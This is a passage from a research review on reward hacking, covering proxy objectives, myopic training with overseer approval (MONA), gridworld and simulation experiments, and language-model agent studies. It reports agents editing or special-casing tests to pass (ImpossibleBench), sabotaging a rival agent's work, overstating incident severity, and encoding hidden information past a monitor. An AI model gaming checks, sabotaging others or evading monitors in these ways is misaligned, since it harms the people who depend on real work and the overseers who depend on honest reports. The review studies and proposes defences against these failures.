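*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses Neth's objection that this model considers only proxies that omit attributes entirely. A designer could instead choose a simple proxy that responds to every attribute. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which these proxies are also catastrophic, meaning that enough optimisation drives true value to its minimum.

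In the two-attribute example, the proxy x + 0.01y rises with both attributes, but trading a point of y for a point of x still gains 0.99. The agent therefore lowers y without limit, and true utility falls without limit too. If the proxy keeps the same mistaken weight but has the right diminishing returns, −2⁻ˣ − 0.01 × 2⁻ʸ, the agent stops at about x = 3.3, where true utility is about −10. Underweighting y a hundredfold then causes only a bounded loss.

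Another of their models measures a proxy by the share of states in which it is correct. For example, an agent might control two switches at a railway junction. People value the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy could match the first three values exactly and still give the crash a value of 1. With ten such switches there are 1,024 settings, and a proxy could be correct for 99.9 percent of them and still have this flaw. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, any error tolerance that allows one wrong state also allows a catastrophic proxy.

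This result concerns which proxies could pass a test, but it doesn't estimate how often training would produce one. It also assumes the agent can bring about any state. If the junction's hardware prevented both switches from turning at once, an agent with this proxy would send both trains straight on.

### Freezing attributes and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies for omissions. In one, the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a true gain, because nothing else changes. But the recommender that starts with 1, 1, 7 and 7 can't improve under this rule, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resources.

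A person could also update the proxy as the world changes. This fails if the agent is wasteful enough, because it might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. If the agent never wastes resources, the person can have the proxy reward whichever attributes currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, and update it when the ranking changes. This guarantees improvement as long as the agent changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't obstruct the updates.

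Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. In the recommender example, the person first gives the agent a proxy made up of revenue and diversity and freezes the other attributes, and the agent moves those two from 1 and 7 to 5 each. Then the person does the same with engagement quality and well-being. True utility reaches its maximum of 20, although each proxy included only two of the four attributes. But the person still has to observe all four attributes to choose the pairs, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that freezing a large and unknown set of attributes is a hard problem.

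### Is a narrow task a proxy for everything else?

Someone who asks a robot for coffee also cares about the carpet, the cat and the neighbours. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* treats the reward function for a narrow task as a proxy for one that captures a person's broad values. The two functions rank policies differently, so the theorem about small variations in policy implies that the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues infer that reward functions must "encode broad human values, or risk being hacked", though they warn against drawing strong conclusions.

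The argument is weaker if the agent can't affect what the task leaves out. Write the true return T of a policy π as the task return P plus a remainder R for everything else the person values:

$$T(\pi) = P(\pi) + R(\pi)$$

If R is the same for every policy the agent could follow, P and T rank all policies identically, and the proxy is unhackable however little it covers. If R varies by at most δ across policies, an agent that maximises P loses at most δ of true value, because it scores at least as well on P as the policy the designer would have preferred and can only do worse on R. δ is close to zero for a chess program that can only move pieces, but not for a robot that carries hot coffee past a child.

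The same paper describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. The designer can remove every such reversal by broadening the proxy to reward cleaning the bedroom as well. Restricting the robot by locking the kitchen also removes them, provided that its policies never leave to chance whether it cleans a room.

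Giving an agent more tools tends to increase δ, and may also make good coverage harder. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt an economic model in which workers neglect the parts of a job that their employer doesn't measure. They assume that each tool adds something to check, and that many pairs of tools add something more, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other. If every pair adds one thing, five tools create 15 things to check and fifty create 1,275. An evaluator who can make only two checks per tool covers 67 percent of them with five tools and 8 percent with fifty.

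These percentages count every check equally, which probably overstates the problem. A single test of the finished product can catch faults in many interactions at once, and some interactions hardly matter. But the number of things an agent can affect may well grow faster than anyone's capacity to measure them.

### Why long horizons reward gaining resources

A broader objective gives an agent more reason to use its freedom of action. Suppose an agent can produce one unit per day, or spend ten days building a second machine and then produce two units per day. Building the machine reduces total output from 15 units to 10 if the job lasts 15 days, but raises it from 365 to 710 if the job lasts a year. The discount factor γ has a similar effect, since building the machine increases total discounted output if γ is 0.99 per day but not if it is 0.9.

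This calculation doesn't depend on what the agent produces. Money, computing power, influence and continued operation are useful for many goals. As Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most reward functions. When *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* appeared the following year, nobody had rigorously established the stronger claim that power-seeking makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic.

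Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a related claim can be proved. They consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy objective which depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. In the situations they study, almost all the outcomes such an agent could produce are much worse than the present. To keep it safe, the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information about what people value. Less competent agents are safe under the same conditions. For example, an untrained humanoid robot just falls over, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the world.

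The researchers conclude that a designer who uses such an objective must limit the agent's capabilities, and that the right limit both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The alternative is to judge actions directly, for example by training an agent to imitate people. That loses much of the appeal of outcome-based objectives, which let a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

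### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Adding to a proxy can also make it worse. If someone chooses vegetables over ice cream, an AI assistant might infer that they enjoy vegetables, when they actually dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful it can be to mistake a means for an end in this way.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which is worth 0. Each attempt to leave has a small chance of taking it to an instrumental state, which is worth −1. From there it can stay or move on to a terminal goal, which has a large reward. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. With a 1 percent chance of leaving and a reward of 100, the best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.

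Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state a reward of 5. Under this proxy, moving on earns an average of 1.03 per step and staying earns 5, so the agent stays forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same result follows from any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, between a state's own reward and the value of what it leads to, if the terminal reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

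The theorem covers only this example, but the paper identifies two features that make other environments vulnerable: states with high rewards are hard to revisit, and states that lead to them are easy to revisit. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a reward function learned from people climbed a ladder towards a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist that keeps getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time and never moves on to longer periods, because a cured patient would stop coming.

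The damage is much greater when the job is long. If the agent has reached the instrumental state and has ten steps left, the strategy that earns the most proxy reward is to wait for nine steps and collect the terminal reward on the last. This earns a true total of 91, while moving on at once would earn about 107. With a thousand steps left, the same strategy has a true total of −899, while the intended behaviour would earn more than 1,000.

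An agent that considers only its next reward avoids the trap. In the instrumental state, it compares 5 for staying with 100 for moving on, and it moves on. In the common state, it leaves only because of the mistaken reward of 5. With the correct reward of −1, it would stay. The short-sighted agent therefore reaches the best policy because of the same error that traps the far-sighted agent.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

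Myopic training means training an agent to maximise only immediate or near-term rewards. It limits an objective's scope in time, while a task-limited agent in Arbital's sense also has bounds on space and effort. But a myopic agent has no reason to do anything useful whose reward comes later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a remedy called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, estimates how useful each action will be for the future. The agent then chooses the action a in state s that maximises

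$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't count towards the choice, so all the planning that training encourages has to make sense to the overseer. The method narrows the scope of what the agent maximises, while the approval can cover anything the overseer thinks of.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks that take at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor now to earn more reward later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every future state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

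They tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent was writing trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received the same rewards, but its training didn't use the reward for the code to reinforce its choice of tests. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

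In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The agent given ordinary training conveyed nationality by making its summaries more positive or negative in tone, which the monitor didn't catch. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

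The third was Camera Dropbox, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn twice the reward. Hacking became more common as the researchers lengthened the agent's optimisation horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that agents hacked in 91.5 percent of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time.

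That is close to a best case, because the team calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced it with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. An agent this weak has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

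How the overseer forms its approval also matters. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action looks sensible before its outcome is known, which excludes much of the feedback that makes reinforcement learning effective.

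MONA therefore reduces capability somewhat. An agent trained with it can outperform its overseer, but is unlikely to find strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise as good. The standard example of such a strategy is AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Dividing the work into smaller steps helps only if the overseer can judge each one.

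### Combining narrow scope with broad coverage

The best argument for a broad objective is that omissions are dangerous when the agent can sacrifice what the designer left out. Restricting scope doesn't remove this danger if the designer cares about things the objective doesn't cover, as with the city that monitored only its highways and pushed congestion onto local streets. The best argument against one is that each added term can have the wrong weight or shape, or reward a means as an end. A wide scope also gives the agent a reason to acquire resources, which let it affect more things that the objective must then cover.

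A job with a small scope is usually safer, as long as its objective covers the things the agent could damage while doing it. An agent with more freedom of action needs a more complete objective. A cleaning robot locked in an attic needs a much less complete objective than one that can move around the whole house, even if both only have to clean the attic.

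## How do flaws in the objective and freedom of action combine?

An agent can game its objective only if the proxy contains an error and the agent can reach a situation in which that error pays. The formula for returns shows why. Write P(π) for a policy's proxy score, T(π) for its true value, and R_P and R_T for the two reward functions. The amount by which the proxy overrates the policy is then

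$$P(\pi) - T(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \left[R_P(s,a) - R_T(s,a)\right] F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where F^π(s, a) is the visit count, as before. Each term multiplies an error in the reward by how often the agent runs into it. A huge error in a situation that the agent never reaches adds nothing to the sum. Neither does a situation that the proxy scores correctly, however often the agent visits it.

If gaming depends on the product of the objective's flaws and the agent's freedom, removing either one prevents it, and extra freedom should do the most harm to agents with the worst proxies. Having both doesn't guarantee gaming, because the agent also has to find an exploit, and the exploit has to earn more reward than honest behaviour would in the same time.

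### A robot with three rooms to clean

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot has only eight policies, so the example can be checked by hand. With the rooms in that order, the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. We can compare three proxies for two versions of the robot. One version can clean any rooms, and the other can clean at most one, perhaps because of its battery.

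| Proxy | Any rooms | At most one room |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | Unhackable | Unhackable |
| [1, 1, 0] | Unhackable | Unhackable |
| [1, 0, 0] | Hackable | Unhackable |
| Best true value available | 3 | 1 |

Skalse and colleagues discuss only the robot that can clean any rooms. The one-room limit is an extension made here.

The single hackable case requires both a poor proxy and a robot free to clean more than one room. In that case, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms together, which is the reversal from the previous section. Adding the bedroom to the proxy removes the reversal, because the one room still missing can't outweigh a room that the proxy counts. The one-room limit also removes it, because no permitted policy cleans both neglected rooms. The same reasoning works for a house with any number of equally valuable rooms. If the proxy rewards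 at least one room, it is hackable exactly when it leaves out two or more rooms and the robot can clean two or more.

This assumes that the robot cannot randomize its choices. If it can, the theorem about small variations in policy applies, and both flawed proxies are hackable even with the limit. For example, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1.

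The limit also cuts the best possible true value from 3 to 1, and it doesn't raise the value that a proxy-maximising robot is guaranteed to deliver under any of the three proxies. With [1, 0, 0], the robot cleans the attic and has no reason to do more, so the guaranteed value is 1 with or without the limit. With [1, 1, 0], the guaranteed value is 2 without the limit and only 1 with it. An unhackable proxy therefore doesn't ensure a good result.

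Wrong weights have a similar effect. Skalse and colleagues point out that the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot would rate the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, which is worth more. Limiting the robot to one room removes this reversal too. But the proxy scores all three rooms equally, so the robot may well clean the attic, worth 1, instead of the kitchen.

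The paper concludes that, to prevent reward hacking in practice, designers must limit the set of possible policies, control optimisation, or stop optimising reward functions altogether. Limiting policies looks unhelpful in the three-room robot example because nothing the robot can do is harmful, so the limit removes only useful work. It looks much better when the agent has an action that is useful only for gaming the objective.

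### A robot that can hide the dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built such a case. CleaningGridWorld is a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four of them and a disposal bin in another. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. Vacuuming picks up the dirt in the robot's cell, or empties the robot if it is at the bin. The robot can carry only one unit of dirt at a time.

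The proxy is a cheap sensor that counts empty or covered cells. It reads 20 at the start and can reach 24. The true reward counts only the units of dirt that reach the bin, and can reach 4. The robot can exploit the proxy by covering dirt, or by picking up a unit and never delivering it, since the sensor counts the cell as empty as soon as the dirt is picked up.

Osei first compared two hand-coded policies on 20 random layouts, one that always covers dirt and one that always delivers it. Then Osei trained a small neural network on the sensor's reward, with 40 steps per episode. (Training also gave a small bonus for approaching the next target, of a kind that provably doesn't change which policy is best.)

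| Agent | Layouts | Final sensor reading | Units delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded, covers dirt | 20 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Hand-coded, delivers dirt | 20 | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the sensor | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Trained on the sensor with a penalty | 1 | 23 | 2 |

The sensor can barely distinguish the two hand-coded policies. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor, the network covered two units of dirt and delivered none.

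To fix this, Osei subtracted a penalty of 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and again if it was still holding dirt when the episode ended. Covering dirt then gains 1 from the sensor but loses 2 from the penalty. The agent trained this way never covered dirt, and it delivered two units.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because this agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. The penalty made honest cleaning worthwhile, but the agent apparently needed examples to discover it, since a delivery takes a sequence of actions and covering takes only one.

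Osei also proves an exact relationship between the three quantities. Let *proxy* be the total rise in the sensor reading over an episode, *true* the number of units delivered, and *cost* the number of units covered plus one if the robot ends the episode holding dirt. Then

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}$$

Each delivered unit of dirt adds 1 to both *proxy* and *true*, while each covered or abandoned unit adds 1 to both *proxy* and *cost*. Untouched dirt adds to none of them. *Cost* therefore equals *proxy* minus *true*, so a designer can penalise the gap without measuring the true objective, but must know both exploits in advance.

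The reported figures are slightly inconsistent. The sensor starts at 20, so the unpenalised agent's final reading of 23 means a rise of 3, but Osei gives the total rise as 2. Either the final reading was really 22, or the agent picked up a third unit and kept it, in which case its cost should be 3. This matters a little because the paper reports that the agent discovered both exploits, and the third unit would be the only trace of the second exploit in its final behaviour. The penalised agent has a cost of 1 and no covers, so it must have ended the episode holding a unit, although the paper describes it as free of abandonment.

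What if the designer simply removed "cover" from the list of actions? Osei didn't train such an agent, but the equation gives the answer. The only cost left is dirt in the robot's possession at the end, and the robot can hold only one unit. Therefore

$$\text{true} \ge \text{proxy} - 1$$

in every episode, for every policy, whatever the layout. A robot that gets the sensor to its maximum must have delivered at least three of the four units. It has to deliver each unit before it can pick up the next, so only the last one is open to abuse. And the limit costs nothing, because covering never helped anyone clean.

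The remaining exploit is harder to remove because it starts with vacuuming, which honest cleaning also requires. Its size depends on another part of the robot's freedom of action, how much dirt it can carry. If the robot could carry four units, it could pick up all the dirt, deliver none of it, and still get a perfect reading without using any rugs.

A better sensor would help just as much as the removal. The following table gives the number of units a robot is certain to deliver if it gets the highest possible proxy score and has enough time. These values follow from the rules of the environment, not from training runs.

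| Proxy | With "cover" | Without "cover" |
|---|---|---|
| Original sensor | 0 | 3 |
| Sensor that detects dirt under rugs | 3 | 3 |
| Count of units delivered | 4 | 4 |

Removing the robot's ability to hide dirt under rugs is worth three units with the original sensor and nothing with either of the other two sensors. Improving the original sensor to detect hidden dirt is worth three units if the robot has rugs and nothing otherwise. Without rugs, there is no hidden dirt for the original sensor to miss, so whether a proxy is flawed in this respect depends on what the agent can do.

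### Nine proxies in four simulations

Both robots are toy examples with flaws chosen for clarity. In 2022, Pan and colleagues studied the question in more realistic simulations. Skalse and colleagues believed this study was the first peer-reviewed work devoted to reward hacking. The agents were small neural networks by today's standards, but the experiment on action precision is still one of the few direct tests of the effect of freedom of action.

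They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, the game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxies had the three types of flaw described earlier: wrong weights, a different measure for the same concept, and too small a domain. For each proxy, they trained networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, then evaluated them on the true reward.

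| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration underpenalised | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes underpenalised | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Domain | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost underpenalised | Weights | No | No |
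| COVID | Political cost ignored | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Movement given too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, meaning that the true reward fell. These included only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, but three of the four that used a different measure. Nine proxies are too few to support a general ranking of these flaws, and the classification is debatable. For example, ignoring political cost looks more like an omission than a different way of measuring the same thing.

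In four of the five cases, the fall came with a sudden change of behaviour at some network size. In the clearest example, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, and the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join it, so average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

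Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated. Pan and colleagues found a substantial positive correlation in most cases, including some where hacking occurred, although it was weaker under trained agents than early in training.

One of the harmless proxies still failed when agents found a bug in the environment. The proxy rewarded the Riverraid agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, lived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so both rewards rose together. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game clock runs on, and they earned a high proxy reward without flying anywhere.

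The insulin case is more a dispute about values than an exploit. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment because they based the true objective on a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At their prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, but the larger networks' treatment was still more expensive overall.

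#### Finer control

Pan and colleagues varied the traffic agent's freedom of action directly by rounding its accelerations more finely while keeping its neural network the same size. The proxy reward stayed roughly level, but the true reward fell.

The direction of this result fits the argument, since finer control adds policies that an agent can use badly. But an agent that sacrifices the true objective for a proxy should gain something on the proxy, and this one gained almost nothing, so it isn't a textbook case of gaming. Finer control may have led training to a different policy with about the same proxy score and a lower true value. Coarse control wouldn't have ruled out the most famous exploit, because a car can brake to a halt on a ramp without setting its acceleration precisely. The result also comes from one simulation, where it was a check on the main experiments with network size.

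Longer training and better information had similar effects. A Riverraid agent with too small a penalty for jerky movement gained both proxy and true reward at first, then lost true reward as training continued. In the COVID simulation, testing more people at random gave the agent a better picture of infections, but its proxy reward barely changed and its true reward fell slightly. The actions available to it stayed the same, so an agent's true reward can fall without any increase in its freedom to act.

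#### Three actions were enough

The COVID agent, which has only three actions, is the best evidence against judging risk by the number of actions available. When its proxy ignored political cost, larger networks learned to tighten restrictions early, before the public saw much sign of infection. This policy was excellent for health and the economy because it kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it might cause public unrest.

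A designer could not sensibly remove any action from that list. Tightening caused political trouble, but it was also how the agent controlled the disease, just as the agent in CleaningGridWorld used vacuuming both to steal and to clean. A designer could instead limit when the agent may tighten, for instance only after a certain number of hospital cases. But this amounts to writing the political harm that the proxy omits into the rules, and anyone who knows enough to do that could probably add it to the proxy.

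Pan and colleagues worried that sudden transitions give little warning, so extrapolating from weaker agents isn't safe. They suggested detection rather than restricting actions. Given one trusted policy of moderate quality, a detector has to flag other policies that behave badly. Their detectors compared each policy's choices of action with the trusted policy's in the same situations. On a scale where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect, results ranged from 45 to 89 percent across five tasks, and every detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task.

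### Later experiments in the same simulations

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, retrained agents in three of these simulations and added a small gardening game in which a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in the sprinkler makes all of them look watered. The table shows each policy's true reward (higher is better). For the trained agents, this is the median of five training runs.

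| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The base policy is a plausible starting point, such as a model of ordinary human driving. In every simulation, training on the proxy produced much worse results than leaving the base policy as it was. The basic finding of 2022 therefore holds up well. The insulin result isn't a strict replication, because Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the objectives, using the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized cost.

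The number of controls an agent has doesn't predict whether it will misbehave. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes four environments with different action spaces. The traffic agent sets ten continuous values at each step, the insulin agent sets one, the tomato robot chooses among four actions, and the COVID agent chooses among three. Agents trained on the flawed proxy misbehave in all four environments.

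In these studies, either restricting the agent's behaviour or correcting its proxy was enough for the agent to improve. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the flawed proxies but penalised agents for straying into states and actions that the base policy rarely visits, where the proxies are less reliable. With the best settings, the agents beat the base policy in every simulation. *Repairing Reward Functions* left the agents' actions unrestricted and corrected the proxy, using comparisons between the trained agent's behaviour and a reference policy's. Its agents also beat the reference policy in every simulation.

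An agent restricted to familiar behaviour gives up some improvement, and the amount varies widely. In the traffic simulation, the best restricted agent achieved about 84 percent of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the COVID simulation, it achieved about 21 percent.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers a designer who knows only that the proxy correlates with the true reward across the situations the reference policy reaches. In situations that policy never reaches, the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues train agents against the worst true reward that fits the known correlation, and their guarantee covers only policies that avoid those unvisited situations. An agent with new tools can often reach new situations, and its past performance gives no assurance about them.

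### Has any study varied both factors together?

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that change one factor at a time. A direct test would train agents under all four combinations of a good or bad proxy and wide or narrow access to actions. No published study appears to have done this, but two come close.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measured how far the true return falls from its peak as optimisation of a proxy continues. In its main experiment, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 combinations of environment and proxy. A follow-up used randomly generated environments with between 2 and 16 actions. Falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward (correlation 0.29) and very slightly smaller when there were more actions (correlation −0.06). The fitted line for the size of the fall declines from about 0.0085 of the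 range of possible returns with 2 actions to 0.0070 with 16.

The paper calls the effect of the number of actions "suprisingly [sic] significant", but it is significant only in the statistical sense. The result counts against the simple idea that every extra action adds risk. But the actions and worlds were random, and each environment was new, so the experiment didn't test how one agent's behavior changes when it gains an extra action. The paper also doesn't report whether the number of actions matters more when the proxy is worse, which is the question here.

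Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, ran a properly crossed experiment with language models. Two copies of the same model each had to get a software release through a shared testing system before a deadline. Each was responsible for its own release, but its permissions also allowed it to cancel or restart the other's work. In half the conditions, an agent's reward was its own score S, between 0 and 100. In the other half, the reward was relative:

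$$R_i = 50 + \frac{S_i - S_j}{2}$$

If agent i is failing with a score of 0 and its rival is heading for 100, agent i's relative reward is 0. Sabotaging the rival raises that reward to 50 without improving either agent's release. Relative reward is therefore a flawed proxy if the designer wants working software.

Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of candidate actions included actions that affect the rival's work, and whether the prompt stated the consequences of those actions. The table shows how many of the 52 runs in each condition included an action against the rival.

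| Reward | Listed | Consequence stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | No | Yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative | No | Yes or no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Relative reward and listing the sabotage action reinforce each other. Relative reward had no effect when the action was unlisted, and listing the action had almost no effect without relative reward. When both were present and the consequence was stated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sabotaged its rival in every run.

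But this experiment varied only what the agents noticed. The tool for interfering was available in every condition, including those where no agent used it. Kanchi concludes that the way a system presents actions drives the behaviour, "not permission alone". The evidence for the effect of presentation is strong for these models, but the experiment can't measure the effect of permission, because permission never changed. The results do add a condition to the argument, which is that an agent may not use an exploit within its reach until something draws attention to it. This offers little protection against an agent that explores its tools more thoroughly.

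Kanchi did restrict access in another simulation, where two agents handled security incidents and competed for a shared slot. Without restrictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and in 15 runs the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. A monitor that blocked any such interference reduced both numbers to zero. Agents could still overstate the severity of their own incidents to jump the queue, and a few did. In one run with a different defence, where a second model vetted each action, this made the other agent miss its deadline. Agents have to set the severity of their own incidents as part of the job, so this exploit remains possible for the same reason as the one with the vacuum.

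To measure each factor's effect, an experiment would have to vary them separately, which is difficult with realistic agents. In Wang and Huang's model, as an agent gains tools, the evaluation becomes less complete and the severity of hacking grows without limit. An experimenter who gave an agent more tools would therefore change both its freedom of action and the completeness of the evaluation, and couldn't tell which had caused the result.

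CleaningGridWorld avoids this problem because a designer can change the sensor and the action list independently. Training agents on its three proxies, with and without "cover", would take six small experiments. If the two factors multiply, removing "cover" should greatly increase deliveries under the original sensor and make little difference under the other two proxies.

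## Do language-model agents game less when their access is restricted?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands and editing files. A designer can delete "cover" from a cleaning robot's list of actions, but a command line alone lets an agent do nearly everything the computer can do. Developers therefore tend to restrict the agent's access instead, by hiding files, making them read-only or moving the scoring out of its reach.

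Restricting access reduces an agent's freedom of action, while changing the scoring so that an exploit gets no credit improves the proxy without affecting that freedom. Most hardening does both, so a drop in gaming doesn't by itself show which change helped.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating on programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. The tasks came from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix real bugs in large software projects. Each task has a written specification and automated tests. A language model altered the tests to contradict the specification, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a copy of a test with a different answer. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises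 prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. Agents were told to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, so they could pass only by cheating.

The eight models were leading ones in 2025, and newer generations have since replaced them all. On SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 54 percent and o3 39 percent. GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time on SWE-bench tasks with two contradictory tests, but only 2.9 percent of the time on LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer. These rates measure how often an agent chooses the proxy when it conflicts with the true objective, but not how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work.

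Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of cheating. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for particular tests, made comparisons succeed whatever the values were, or kept track of earlier calls so that the same input could give different outputs. Only the first requires permission to change the tests. The other three require only the ability to write code, which agents need to do the task.

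The researchers then compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks:

| Access to tests | Cheating | Honest performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Frequent | High |
| Read only | Lower, but special-casing and rigged comparisons survive | About as high |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

Read-only access worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. It reduced cheating less in agents that used other methods. When GPT-5 and o3 cheated on the tasks with contradictory tests, both models used all four kinds of cheating, each in more than 14 percent of cases.

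Hiding the tests stopped nearly all successful cheating, but honest performance also fell, probably because honest agents use the tests too. Tests often settle details that a specification leaves open, and an agent can run them to find its own mistakes.

Neither restriction is purely a matter of removing actions. In the read-only condition, the researchers restored any edited tests before scoring, so an edit would have earned nothing even if an agent had managed to make one. In the hidden condition, the agent could still write code that satisfied the altered test, but it had no way to know what that code was. The near-zero rate therefore says little about whether the agents would have cheated if they had known how. (A few agents did pass hidden tests, mostly, it seems, by writing code general enough to accommodate unexpected ones.)

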